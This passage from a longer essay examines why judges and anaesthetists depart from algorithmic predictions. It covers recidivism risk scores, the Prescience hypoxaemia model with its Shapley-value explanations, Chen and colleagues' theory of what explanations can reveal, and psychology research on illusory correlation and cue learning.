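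Overall incarceration did not fall either. Defendants just below the cutoff were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, but high-risk defendants received longer sentences, which offset the leniency towards low-risk ones. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a separate study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, which found that people with low scores received markedly less jail time. Both results can be true if judges shifted punishment from low-risk to high-risk defendants.

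Judges might not have prevented much crime by following the score more closely, because it was a weak predictor. Its AUC was 0.579, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Stevenson and Doleac's own model, which used more cues and a more flexible method, reached only 0.591.

### Could different aims explain the overrides?

Stevenson and Doleac think that judges were lenient to young offenders because they considered them less to blame, not because they misjudged their risk of reoffending. In their 2024 article, they say only that the departures are "suggestive of alternative objectives". The long legal tradition of leniency toward the young makes their explanation plausible. But nobody recorded what the judges believed about age and reoffending, and a judge who thought that most young offenders would soon grow out of crime might have passed the same sentences.

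Some judges reject the predictions themselves. Stevenson and Doleac cite a survey in which 38% of Virginia judges said they relied mainly on their own experience. They also quote a judge who commented, "I also don't go to psychics". In Pennsylvania, judges routinely ignored a sentencing tool and called it "useless", according to a Montreal AI Ethics Institute article about interviews with 23 judges and other legal officials. These judges doubted the whole tool rather than a particular pattern.

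Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges' reluctance to jail young people also affects bail decisions, where the law usually allows them to consider only risk. If so, researchers studying bail may mistake leniency for poor prediction. Angelova and colleagues tested this by comparing judges with the algorithm within groups defined by age, race, education and the seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. General leniency towards the young cannot explain why a judge misjudges which of two young defendants is riskier, so it probably explains little of the main result. Mercy that depends on individual circumstances, such as a sick child at home, could still explain some of it.

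Researchers who assume less about judges' aims reach more cautious conclusions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Ashesh Rambachan, using the same data as Kleinberg and colleagues, estimated that at least 20% of judges, and possibly many more, made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

Judges' aims also affect when they agree with an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed. The judges' beliefs about defendants are unlikely to have changed and reversed so quickly. Albright found that recommendations for leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, and suggests that these recommendations protect judges from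 blame if a release goes wrong. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, reports that adding recommendations changed bail decisions even when the predictions stayed the same.

Researchers could ask judges to estimate the probability of reoffending before they choose a sentence, which would help show whether judges who depart from a risk score disbelieve it or have a different aim. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a 60% chance of reoffending and still chooses probation understands that young defendants are more likely to reoffend, but has decided that something else matters more. If the judge instead estimates 20% because the defendant is young, he or she wrongly believes that youth lowers the risk.

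## Low blood oxygen in surgery: familiar cues, different weights

A judge may reject a sound prediction out of mercy, but an anaesthetist has no comparable reason to rank patients differently from a model that predicts low blood oxygen. Anaesthetists want to prevent low blood oxygen, know the physiology behind it and already watch most of the measurements that such a model uses. In the best-known experiment, they predicted it much better with the model's help but still did worse than the model alone. This suggests that disbelief and conflicting aims are not the only obstacles to using a model's predictions well.

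### Why a few minutes' warning matters

Hypoxaemia, a low level of oxygen in the arterial blood, can disturb or stop the heart and damage the brain. During surgery, anaesthetists watch for it with a pulse oximeter, a sensor that usually clips onto a fingertip and estimates the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. The World Health Organization recommends intervening when this reading, called SpO2, falls below 94%, and treats a reading below 90% as an emergency.

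An oximeter shows a drop in blood oxygen only once it has begun. *Management of hypoxia during anaesthesia* (2009), a guide for clinicians, tells them to respond by giving high-flow oxygen, considering ventilating the patient by hand, and checking the probe, the other equipment, and the patient's airway and breathing. With five minutes' warning, an anaesthetist might notice that the patient's breaths have become shallow and correct this before the oxygen falls.

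Anaesthetists get little practice at predicting these events. *Hybrid Gradient Boosting Trees and Neural Networks for Forecasting Operating Room Data* (2018) cites a study of two hospitals that found one event for every 29 hours of surgery. Erion, Chen and colleagues (2017) point out in *Anesthesiologist-level forecasting of hypoxemia with only SpO2 data using deep learning* that anaesthetists train to manage an unconscious patient, not to forecast hypoxaemia.

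### How Prescience divides the risk among cues

*Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, 2017) describes Prescience, a system developed from the records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals. Before an operation, Prescience estimates the risk that hypoxaemia will occur at some point during it. During surgery, it estimates the risk that SpO2 will fall to 92% or lower in the next five minutes. It uses 3,797 cues for the starting estimate and 3,905 for the real-time one, but many are versions of the same measurement, such as averages of the oxygen readings over different lengths of time.

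Prescience uses gradient-boosted trees. Each tree applies a short series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the patient's breaths are smaller than a certain volume, and ends in a number that raises or lowers the predicted risk. Training adds the trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. The real-time model has 1,242 trees and was trained on about eight million moments during surgery. Unlike the linear models for hotel reviews and recidivism, it can represent cues whose effects depend on each other. For example, shallow breathing could affect the predicted risk more in a heavy patient than in a light one.

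Nobody can follow a prediction through 1,242 trees, so Lundberg and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a group. Imagine revealing a patient's cues to the model one by one and noting how much each changes the prediction. The change depends on which cues the model already has, so the method averages over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

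Here φᵢ is the contribution of cue i, M is the number of cues, and f(S) is the model's prediction using only the cues in set S. The sum covers every set that leaves out cue i. With thousands of cues, there are too many sets to check, so Prescience groups related cues and approximates the sum.

Suppose that shallow breathing alone raises a patient's risk score by 0.2, a high body mass index (BMI) alone raises it by 0.4, and the two together raise it by 1.0. Shallow breathing adds 0.2 if it is counted before BMI and 0.6 if it is counted after, so its contribution is the average, 0.4. BMI adds 0.4 if counted first and 0.8 if counted second, so its contribution is 0.6, and the two contributions add up to the full 1.0.

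Prescience adds the cues' contributions on a logarithmic scale, which is equivalent to multiplying the odds of hypoxaemia. In one case from Lundberg and colleagues, a normal pulse multiplies the odds by 0.75, a low volume of air per breath by 1.4, a high BMI by 1.9 and everything else by 1.2, giving 2.4 times the typical odds. The display shows cues that raise the risk in purple and those that lower it in green. During the operation, an anaesthetist can change how much air the ventilator delivers but not the patient's BMI.

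### Five anaesthetists and replayed operations

Lundberg and colleagues tested Prescience by replaying recorded operations on a website for five practising anaesthetists. The anaesthetists judged the starting risk in 198 cases and the risk over the next five minutes at 523 moments during surgery. For each, they estimated how many times higher or lower than normal the risk was. They had Prescience's estimate and explanation for about half the cases and only the patient's data for the rest, and nobody judged the same case both ways.

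The table gives the AUC, which here is the chance that a case with hypoxaemia gets a higher risk estimate than one without. The last column shows how much of the gap between the anaesthetists and the model closed when they had its help.

| Prediction | Anaesthetists alone | Anaesthetists with Prescience | Prescience alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 70% |
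| Next five minutes | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 80% |

This is a much better result than in the recidivism experiments, where help from a model made no significant difference. The anaesthetists were evidently willing to change their estimates a good deal. But every anaesthetist who had help saw both the model's estimate and the explanation, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of understanding the explanation from the effect of simply moving closer to the model's estimate.

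Lundberg and colleagues conclude from the remaining gap that when anaesthetists departed from Prescience's estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right. The AUC measures how often a case with hypoxaemia is ranked as riskier than a case without it. Out of 100 such pairs, Prescience ranked about 81 correctly during surgery, while anaesthetists using it ranked about 78 correctly, so their changes must have spoiled about three more pairs than they corrected. For predictions made before surgery, the net loss was about seven pairs.

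Some of these changes may not have been deliberate disagreements. An anaesthetist who doubled every one of the model's estimates would differ from it in every case but keep all the cases in the same order. One who used the scale inconsistently could change the order while trying to follow the model. Lundberg and colleagues also pooled the answers of several anaesthetists, who may have interpreted "three times the normal risk" differently.

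The anaesthetists also could not examine the patient, as they would in an operating room, and the records were incomplete. When four anaesthetists listed the factors they considered most important before surgery, lung disease came second and asthma fourth. Neither had much weight in Prescience, because the hospitals' anaesthesia records captured them poorly. An anaesthetist who had just talked to a patient with severe asthma could have a good reason to raise the model's estimate.

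### Direction and weight

A cue's direction is whether it raises or lowers the risk, and its weight is how much it does so. People can give every cue the same direction as a model and still rank patients differently than the model does, because they give the cues different weights.

In an invented example, a patient gets warning points for oxygen, exhaled carbon dioxide and ventilation pressure. Patient A has two points for oxygen and none for the others. Patient B has none for oxygen, two for carbon dioxide and one for pressure. An anaesthetist who weights the three measures equally gives A two points and B three, and so worries more about B. A model that counts each oxygen point three times gives A six and B three. Every warning point raises the estimated risk in both assessments, so an explanation that showed only whether each measure raises or lowers the risk would not reveal why the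 assessments differ.

Prescience's predictions mostly agreed with the anaesthetists' views on whether a given factor raised or lowered risk. It predicted higher risk for patients who were older, heavier or already seriously ill, and for those with shallow breaths or low blood pressure. Lundberg and colleagues report that these patterns broadly matched the medical literature and what the anaesthetists said they looked for.

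To compare the weights, Lundberg and colleagues trained a second model to imitate the anaesthetists' unaided estimates. Prescience depended strongly on recent oxygen readings. The anaesthetists seemed to give those readings no more weight than other cues, such as exhaled carbon dioxide and peak ventilation pressure. This evidence is rough, since the imitation model learned from only 523 moments, compared with Prescience's eight million, and the anaesthetists' answers may have been inconsistent.

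Erion and colleagues provide stronger evidence that the anaesthetists gave too little weight to the oxygen readings. They trained a neural network on only the previous hour's SpO2, one reading per minute, and tested it on the same 523 moments. It had an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.66 for the anaesthetists, who had those readings and everything else in the record. The network relied on an unsurprising pattern, in which drops in oxygen raised the predicted risk and recent drops raised it more.

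Prescience, which used all the cues, scored 0.81 on these moments. About half of its lead over the anaesthetists could therefore come from making better use of one cue they already watched, and the other half from combining that cue with the rest. This split is approximate because the two models were of different types.

The choice of cases may help explain why the anaesthetists underused the oxygen readings. In every real-time case, SpO2 had stayed at 95% or above for the previous ten minutes, so no oximeter reading required action. An anaesthetist may see both 96% and 99% as normal and look elsewhere for signs of trouble, whereas a model can learn from millions of examples how much more often a drop follows 96% than 99%.

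Erion and colleagues wonder whether anaesthetists would have predicted better if they had seen less data, perhaps only the oxygen readings. The experiment did not test this, but it would fit the recidivism studies, in which people gained almost nothing from ten additional pieces of information.

Combining cues before surgery was probably a different kind of problem from combining them during it. For the starting risk, a linear model did almost as well as the boosted trees, so an anaesthetist could in principle have matched most of Prescience's performance by weighting each cue suitably and adding up the results. For the real-time risk, the trees did clearly better than a linear model, so how much a cue mattered must have depended partly on the other cues. A display of each cue's contribution for one patient does not show how those contributions would change for the next.

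Anaesthetists do sometimes disbelieve a model. In *Intraoperative prediction of postanaesthesia care unit hypotension*, Palla, Hyland and colleagues (2021) asked nine anaesthetists to predict low blood pressure after surgery in 192 cases. The anaesthetists gave an estimate, then saw the model's estimate and its five most important cues, and could revise their own. Their AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.74, while the model alone scored 0.82. In questionnaires and interviews, they said they doubted the model when its predictions and cues did not fit their clinical judgment.

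These anaesthetists closed only about half the gap, compared with 70% to 80% for those who used Prescience. Disbelief may be part of the reason, but they had also given their own answer before they saw the model's, which could have made them reluctant to change it much. Palla and colleagues describe these doubts but do not establish how often the doubts made a prediction worse.

### Patterns that look odd

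Some patterns in Prescience are harder to interpret than the effect of age or weight. For example, Prescience predicted more hypoxaemia when the carbon dioxide in a patient's breath, which anaesthetists measure at the end of each exhalation, fell below 35 mmHg. Someone who knows that fast, deep breathing clears carbon dioxide might take a low reading to mean that the patient is well ventilated and therefore safe.

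Lundberg and colleagues offer several explanations for the pattern. A low reading may result from too little air movement, a blocked airway, chronic lung disease, critical illness or too much ventilation. These causes call for different responses, so an anaesthetist who sees "low carbon dioxide" in purple knows that the risk is higher but not what to do.

The cue is familiar, however, and the imitation model suggests that the anaesthetists already gave it considerable weight. Clinicians can also use it well. *Capnography monitoring reduces incidence of hypoxia in older patients undergoing gastrointestinal endoscopy*, a randomised trial, found that monitoring exhaled carbon dioxide reduced low oxygen under sedation, although sedation is a different setting from general anaesthesia.

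The oxygen setting, the share of oxygen in the gas the patient breathes, has a more misleading pattern. Risk rose when the setting was below 40%, as one would expect, but it also rose at high settings. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that the second rise may be due to confounding, where a third factor is related to both the cue and the outcome. Anaesthetists probably give more oxygen to patients they are already worried about, and those patients are more likely to become hypoxaemic despite it. If so, a high setting is a useful warning sign, but turning it down could harm the patient.

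The hospital was also an important cue for the starting risk. One of the two hospitals was a major trauma centre, whose injured patients were more prone to hypoxaemia. This cue stopped mattering once surgery was under way, presumably because the real-time measurements captured the same differences between patients. A model that relies on the hospital cue before surgery would have trouble predicting risk at a third hospital.

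Anaesthetists in the recorded operations were constantly acting to keep oxygen up, and Lundberg and colleagues could not identify all those actions and remove them from the data. Prescience therefore always predicts what will happen under usual care, not if the anaesthetist does nothing. A patient may have a low predicted risk because anaesthetists normally treat such patients promptly. An anaesthetist who waits because the predicted risk is low could cause the patient's blood oxygen to fall.

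Any of these patterns could have led an anaesthetist to reject a prediction, but Lundberg and colleagues do not report which cues were shown when the harmful changes occurred. The agreement about directions, the neglected oxygen readings and the large improvement with help suggest that the anaesthetists struggled mainly to weigh the cues, not to believe them. Researchers could test this more directly by checking whether anaesthetists moved further from the model's prediction when an odd pattern dominated the explanation than when a familiar one did.

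### Hypoxaemia prediction in 2026

Lundberg and colleagues called for trials during live operations, and the University of Washington's *Prescience interpretable machine learning system for predicting complications during surgery* (2018) said that the team planned to refine the system further before putting it into operating rooms. Much of the later work has instead produced new models. In *Machine learning-based prediction of intraoperative hypoxemia for pediatric patients* (2023), Park, Lee and colleagues used measurements taken every two seconds to predict low oxygen in children one minute ahead. Children have smaller oxygen reserves than adults, so their oxygen levels can fall faster.

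In *Hypoxemia prediction in pediatric patients under general anesthesia using machine learning*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2026) trained four such models on children treated in Seoul and tested them on 134 children at a second hospital, in Daejeon. The boosted trees did best on other patients from Seoul, with an AUC of 0.86, but worst in Daejeon, with 0.79, so choosing a model from the Seoul results alone would have meant picking the worst one for Daejeon. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, scored 0.79 in Seoul and 0.85 in Daejeon.

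Adding other measurements to the oxygen readings helped here too, raising the boosted trees' AUC in Seoul from 0.77 to 0.86. But Baek and colleagues did not compare their models with anaesthetists, so their results don't show whether doctors weigh these cues differently.

Their models would also produce many false alarms. In Daejeon, low oxygen followed only 1.4% of the one-minute segments, and about 6% of the transformer's alarms were right, averaged over different levels of sensitivity (its average precision). Alarms might be even less reliable in ordinary use, because Baek and colleagues included only children whose oxygen had dropped below 95% at least once during surgery.

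The AUC does not show this problem because it does not depend on how common an event is. Suppose an alarm catches 60% of hypoxaemic events and also goes off at 10% of other moments. In Lundberg and colleagues' real-time test, where hypoxaemia followed about a third of the moments, three in four alarms would be right. In ordinary surgical data, Erion and colleagues found hypoxaemia after only 1.7% of moments. At that rate, fewer than one alarm in ten would be right. An anaesthetist who ignored most of these alarms would usually be correct, but could easily get used to ignoring the important ones.

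No prospective trial seems to have tested whether anaesthetists prevent more hypoxaemia during surgery when they have a model's predictions. Mevik, Woldaregay and colleagues (2026), in *Application of AI Models for Preventing Surgical Complications*, searched for prospective studies of AI models and found 19 published up to January 2025. Eleven were about low blood pressure and none were about low oxygen during surgery. The value of explanations is equally uncertain. Wang, Song and Wang (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, whose search ran to March 2026, found no prospective trial comparing how AI with and without explanations affected surgical patients. They also warn that Shapley values can divide credit arbitrarily among cues that rise and fall together, as many measurements in an operating room do.

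Trials on related problems cast doubt on whether the gains from replayed cases would carry over to live surgery. *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) describes a randomised trial in which 89 clinicians working remotely assessed 5,071 surgical patients. Those who saw a model's predictions agreed with it more, but their AUC was not significantly higher. It was 0.79 for predicting death, compared with 0.78 without the model, and 0.73 for kidney injury, compared with 0.69. The 95% confidence intervals are consistent with a gain of up to about 0.1, slightly less than the 0.12 that anaesthetists gained from Prescience in real-time prediction.

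Better predictions would not necessarily help patients either. *Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care* reports a randomised trial in which a remote team used real-time alerts and case reviews to advise anaesthetists during surgery. Among the about 69,000 patients analysed for breathing problems, 3.2% of those with this support and 3.2% of those without it had respiratory failure after surgery.

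Warnings about low blood pressure have had more success in at least one small trial. *Advancing a Hybrid Decision-Making Model in Anesthesiology* describes the trial, in which 60 patients received either standard care or monitoring with the Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial warning system. When the predicted risk passed 85%, clinicians followed a set procedure for finding and treating the cause, so they did not have to decide how much weight to give the warning. Patients monitored with the index spent a median of 8 minutes with low blood pressure, compared with 33 minutes under standard care. However, a meta-analysis of trials of the index found a reduction that was not statistically significant, and Mevik and colleagues note that the manufacturer funded most of the studies of the index they reviewed.

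## Prior beliefs and the limits of explanations

An anaesthetist who used Prescience could see which measurements had raised the predicted risk and by how much, but the display did not show whether the prediction was right for that patient. Chen and colleagues (2022) argue that most explanations in use have this limit because software computes them from the model alone. People can overcome it only by drawing on what they already believe about the task, but those beliefs can also make a sound pattern look wrong.

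### The true rule, the model's rule and the error

Chen and colleagues describe a prediction task with three functions. The true rule, f, gives the right answer for a case x, such as whether a defendant will return to court. The model's rule, g, gives the predicted label. The error, z, marks the cases in which the two differ:

z(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x), and 0 otherwise

None of these depends on what anyone knows. A person has their own version of each, written fᴴ, gᴴ and zᴴ, with H for human. fᴴ is the person's view of the right answer, gᴴ is what they expect the model to predict, and zᴴ is whether they think the model is wrong. All three depend on the person's beliefs about the task, such as that older people seldom reoffend, and these beliefs may be false.

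The distinction helps clarify what researchers mean when they report that an explanation improved "understanding". Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 papers and found that every measure concerned one of the three functions. Asking people to guess the model's output measures gᴴ, recording when they override the model measures zᴴ, and scoring their final decisions measures fᴴ. When a task has two possible answers and people can see the model's prediction, measuring zᴴ is equivalent to measuring fᴴ, because anyone who thinks the prediction is wrong has to choose the other answer.

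Common explanations, including highlighted words and Shapley values, describe how the model responds to its inputs but do not compare its answers with the true ones. Chen and colleagues prove that such explanations can help people work out what the model will predict when the predicted label is hidden. They also prove that when the label is visible, an explanation cannot improve people's knowledge of the right answer or of the model's error beyond what they learn from the label, unless they already have beliefs about the task.

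Their example of an alien who sorts news by topic without knowing any human language shows why. Suppose a model labels two articles "sport" and highlights "basketball" in both. One reports a match and the other a player's trial for tax fraud. A human reader would suspect that the second label is wrong, but the alien sees only the same string of symbols highlighted in each. After enough articles, the alien could predict the model's labels very well, including the wrong ones, without knowing which were wrong. It would do best to accept every label, which would make it as accurate as the model.

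Chen and colleagues conclude from this that complementary performance is impossible in a discovery task without extra assumptions about what people believe. Emulation tasks are different because the person already knows f. Someone who can see that a photograph shows a dog needs no explanation to know that the label "cat" is wrong. An explanation may still help a developer find the cause of the model's mistake, which is why explanations have been more useful for debugging models than for making decisions.

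The corollary leaves plenty of room for explanations to help, since every real participant knows more than the alien. Its main consequence is that researchers who expect an explanation to help people predict recidivism better than a model should be able to name the belief about defendants that would let people spot the model's mistakes.

### Whether a confidence score escapes the proof

The proof treats g as known. Someone who knows the model's whole rule and the case in front of them learns nothing from an explanation, because they could have worked it out themselves. But a real decision-maker sees only a label, so an explanation can add information, such as how confident the model is. Chen and colleagues count confidence scores as explanations in their review. If a model's confidence is well calibrated, a label given with 55% confidence is much more likely to be wrong than one given with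 95%.

They deal with part of this problem through an assumption, which is that g contains no information that could improve its own label. In a task with two answers, a calibrated model chooses the one it rates above 50%, so even its least confident label is a better bet than the alternative. This protects the claim about the right answer. It does not protect the claim about the model's error, as an invented example shows:

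| Model's confidence | Cases | Right labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Low | 20 | 12 | 8 |

The alien might know nothing about the task except that low confidence goes with more mistakes. If it then suspects all 20 low-confidence labels, it will suspect half of the wrong labels and only 14% of the right ones. Chen and colleagues define a better understanding of error as a higher correlation between the person's view of the error and the real error. That correlation is about 0.33 here, whereas the label alone gave the alien no way to tell right labels from wrong ones, so the theorem is too strong if taken literally.

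The alien still could not use what it had learned to improve accuracy. Overriding the 20 doubtful labels would correct eight and make 12 correct ones wrong, lowering accuracy from 84% to 80%. So the corollary about complementary performance still holds, at least when the model is calibrated and the person has no other information.

Suppose the alien is replaced by a person who, working alone, is right 70% of the time on easy and hard cases alike. If this person accepts the 80 confident labels and decides the other 20 unaided, they will get 72 + 14 = 86 right, more than the model's 84 or their own 70, without examining any cue in the model's reasoning. So the belief that the corollary requires can simply be the person's own answer, with the confidence score showing when to use it. Bansal and colleagues' teams may have done something like this with beer reviews, where people who saw the model's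 label and confidence did better than people or the model alone.

Confidence scores won't always work so well. People may struggle with the same cases as the model, and some models are poorly calibrated. In Xu and colleagues' test, GPT-5-mini's confidence was about as high when it was wrong as when it was right.

The theorem does not apply to explanations that include information about the true answers. Chen and colleagues recommend such explanations and suggest, for example, telling people that the model is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important cue. A figure like this could have helped the student who doubted that violent charges go with compliance, since the colours on the screen came only from g. Showing similar past cases with their true outcomes has the same advantage.

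### How a belief can help or mislead

According to Chen and colleagues, an ordinary explanation can help in two ways. It can give people new beliefs to apply to later cases, for instance if they work out why someone inventing a hotel stay would name the city. It can also activate beliefs they already have, which may lead them to object that a cue has no bearing on the outcome (a judgment of relevance) or that it points the wrong way (a judgment of mechanism). For example, someone who believes that education lowers the risk of reoffending will be suspicious when a model treats a degree as a reason to predict a new offence.

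Such suspicion is useful only if the belief helps people pick out the model's mistakes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, but one of their examples shows how easily a belief can mislead people. They write that people recognise that "Chicago" should not be used to detect deceptive reviews, so a prediction that relies on it may be more likely to be wrong. In the hotel reviews, however, the word was a valid cue, and people who acted on this objection would have rejected good predictions.

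In a task with two answers, overriding a model improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are correct. Someone who overrides it whenever its explanation contradicts a belief therefore gains only if the model is wrong in more than half of those cases, and even a belief that is true of most cases could easily fail to meet that condition. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases and its explanations contradict a person's belief in 30 of the 100. Overriding all 30 helps only if they include more than 15 of the model's 20 mistakes. If the pattern that the person doubts is sound, the model should be wrong about as often in those 30 cases as in the rest, which means about six mistakes, and overriding them all would cut accuracy from 80% to 62%.

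People need beliefs about the task to find a model's mistakes, but the model is most useful where those beliefs are wrong. An explanation shows them that the model conflicts with a belief, but they can't tell from the explanation alone which is wrong.

### Predicting income from named and unnamed cues

Chen and colleagues studied how beliefs affect people's response to a model by asking 242 people on Prolific, an online research platform, to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile contained only age and education. Participants also saw a prediction and an explanation that highlighted one of these two cues as the important one. The researchers wrote the predictions and explanations themselves, instead of using a trained model, so that they could control how well these matched people's beliefs.

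The researchers hid the names of the cues from 106 participants, who instead saw "feature A" and "feature B" with values such as 0.85 and 0.13. These participants agreed with the model's predictions 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the 136 who saw the real names. Chen and colleagues conclude that people without usable beliefs tend to follow the model.

The other part of the analysis covers the 70 people in the named group who had told the researchers beforehand that they thought income rises with both education and age, and that education matters more. Each person judged eight profiles, four of people in their mid-twenties with a master's degree and four of people in their late forties who had left education after middle school. The table shows the predictions for the young graduates. The predictions for the older people were the reverse, and the agreement figures combine both groups.

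| Prediction for a young graduate | Highlighted cue | Which beliefs it fits | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $50,000 | Education | Both | 90.7% |
| Below $50,000 | Age | Income rises with the cue | 25.0% |
| Below $50,000 | Education | Education matters more | 22.1% |
| Above $50,000 | Age | Neither | 83.6% |

Agreement was still 83.6% when the explanation contradicted both beliefs, so a contradicted belief does not by itself explain the fall from 90.7% to 25.0% or 22.1%. The high figures come from cases with the same predicted label. Someone who thinks education matters most already expects a young graduate to earn more than $50,000, and will accept that prediction and reject the opposite one almost regardless of the explanation. Chen and colleagues point out that the two low figures cannot show that explanations had any effect, because people who ignored the explanations would have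 given the same answers.

The fair comparison is between 90.7% and 83.6% agreement, because only the highlighted cue differed. That seven-point difference was statistically significant, but changing the label from the expected one to the unexpected one lowered agreement by about 64 points on average. The explanation seems to have mattered mostly when it was close to absurd. For young graduates, agreement fell from 86% to 74% when the explanation implied that they earned a lot because they were young. For the older people with little schooling, it fell only from 96% to 93%.

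The comparison between named and unnamed cues also depends on how many of the predictions are surprising. Half of them ran against what most people would expect, which kept agreement low in the named group. The 70 people with the assumed beliefs agreed with about 87% of expected labels and 24% of unexpected ones. At those rates, agreement would have exceeded the unnamed group's 70.6% if fewer than about a quarter of the predictions had been surprising. A good model of income would presumably surprise people less often than this one did. Preventing people from applying their beliefs makes them more compliant when a model's predictions often contradict those beliefs, but it could make them less compliant when the predictions usually match.

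The experiment measured agreement, not accuracy, so it cannot show whether any of the overrides were mistakes. It does show that people's beliefs strongly affect which predictions they reject, and the argument about counterintuitive patterns depends on this. But participants mostly seem to have compared the model's answer with their own and paid much less attention to its explanation.

### Three routes to an override

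*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023, led by a different Chen) examines this process more closely. In the study, 26 people thought aloud as they predicted incomes from census profiles or professions from biographies. Each person judged 16 cases alone and then the same 16 with the help of a real model. For eight of these cases, the explanation showed the weight of each cue. For the other eight, it showed the two most similar cases from the training data, with their true answers.

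The researchers found that people overrode the model in three ways. Some had a strong view of the answer. One participant who saw a truck driver's profile thought private hauliers earned well and decided to "ignore the AI prediction". Others used their beliefs about individual cues to find fault with the explanation, as the 2022 theory describes. The rest overrode the model based on their ideas about what AI systems do badly.

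People with weak prior beliefs about the answer studied the explanation more closely. If they found nothing wrong with it, or could not make sense of it, they tended to accept the AI's label. Some also adjusted their beliefs to fit the prediction, which can happen as easily when the prediction is wrong as when it is right. For example, one participant saw the label "professor" next to highlighted medical words, decided that the person could be a professor of medicine, and accepted the label.

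When participants disagreed with the model about a cue, they often disagreed about its weight. One agreed that age was important for income but was surprised by how much it counted. Others combined cues into something the model did not display, such as a person's career stage, and then criticised the model for giving age too little weight. These participants accepted the direction of every cue, as the anaesthetists mostly did with Prescience.

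In a study by Chen, Liao and colleagues, explanations that highlighted words by cue weight did not make people more accurate than they were alone, and made them accept more of the model's wrong answers. When the explanations showed similar cases instead, people accepted fewer wrong answers, and the teams were more accurate than either people or the model alone. The researchers think highlighting interfered with people's own judgment. One participant complained that it made them "think less", and another scanned the coloured words instead of reading the biography. With similar cases, people could form their own view first and then compare.

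The 2022 theorem suggests another reason. The similar cases came with their true answers, so they contained information about f that no set of cue weights could provide. But someone who copied the true answer of the nearest case would have been right only 63% of the time on incomes and 60% on professions, so people also had to judge whether the cases were alike in the ways that mattered.

This success is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers deliberately chose many cases that the models got wrong. The income model's accuracy was 81% in general but only 62.5% in the study. That lowers the break-even ratio from 4.2 to 1.7, so people could make far more mistaken overrides and still be more accurate than the model alone. The sample was also small, and 42% of the participants considered themselves experts in machine learning. The study is better evidence of how people decide to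 override a model than of how often their overrides are right.

It also complicates the claim that people fail because they disbelieve the model's patterns. Cue weights led these participants to accept too many wrong answers, much as the heatmap did for people judging hotel reviews. An explanation that looks reasonable gives people no reason to object to a wrong prediction.

### Seeing the relations one expects

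Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people often keep a false belief even after seeing many cases, and that they can take evidence against the belief as support for it. They call this error illusory correlation. In *Illusory Correlation*, Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld (2015) follow Loren Chapman in defining it as reporting a relation that does not exist, is weaker than reported or runs in the opposite direction.

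Chapman and Chapman demonstrated the effect in 1967 with the Draw-a-Person test, in which clinicians infer someone's personality from how they draw people. Of the clinicians they surveyed, 91% said unusual eyes were a sign of suspiciousness and 82% said a large head was a sign of intelligence. Earlier studies had found no such relations. The Chapmans then gave students drawings, each paired at random with statements about the person who had supposedly made it, so no feature of the drawings went with any trait. The students still reported the same relations as the clinicians.

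In 1969 the Chapmans repeated the experiment with the Rorschach inkblot test and supposed signs of homosexuality, which psychiatrists then classed as a disorder. Clinicians again reported plausible signs, and students found the same signs in materials where the true correlation was zero. The Chapmans also found that clinicians overlooked valid signs that seemed odd. This resembles the problem with counterintuitive patterns, because the clinicians favored cues that made sense to them over cues that worked.

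Training does not necessarily protect people from seeing false relations. Watts and colleagues describe a 1976 study in which Dowling and Graham paired scales from a standard personality questionnaire with unrelated descriptions of behaviour. Undergraduates reported false relations for six of the ten descriptions, and graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire did so for nine. People also see false relations outside clinical psychology. In *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, King and Koehler (2000) found this when they paired handwriting samples with personality profiles at random.

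Watts and colleagues suggest that people pay too much attention to cases in which the cue and the outcome occur together. Checking whether violent charges go with violations requires four numbers: how many people with violent charges violated and how many did not, and the same two counts for everyone else. Anyone who believes that violent defendants are bad risks can remember many who missed court or were rearrested. The belief looks wrong only when they compare violent defendants with drug defendants, who have a higher violation rate, and people thinking about violence have little reason to make that comparison.

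In these experiments, people saw relations that did not exist. Learning a counterintuitive pattern from a model is harder, because people have to give up a relation they expect and learn a different one.

### Learning inverse and curved relations

Psychologists have studied this kind of learning with a simple task. A participant sees one or more cues, predicts a number or a category, and then learns the right answer, often for a hundred trials or more. *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) lists 315 publications on the subject, most of them written decades before people could see a model's explanations.

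The psychologist Brehmer proposed that people facing such a task first assume that the outcome rises with the cue, then try the idea that it falls, and only later consider curves. He tested this in five experiments with 140 students, published in 1974. Rising relations came to mind most readily, falling ones less so and U-shaped ones least. Students learned the relations in that order and, when asked what rules they were trying, reported them in the same order. *Learning Functional Relations Based on Experience With Input-Output Pairs*, by Busemeyer, Byun and colleagues, treats it as well established that people learn rising relations more easily than falling ones, and relations that run in one direction more easily than those that turn back.

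This default may even have affected the people who saw unnamed cues in the income experiment. Someone with no beliefs about feature A should have accepted every prediction, but these participants rejected 29% of them. A high value of feature A next to a prediction of low income could have looked wrong simply because people expect high numbers to go together.

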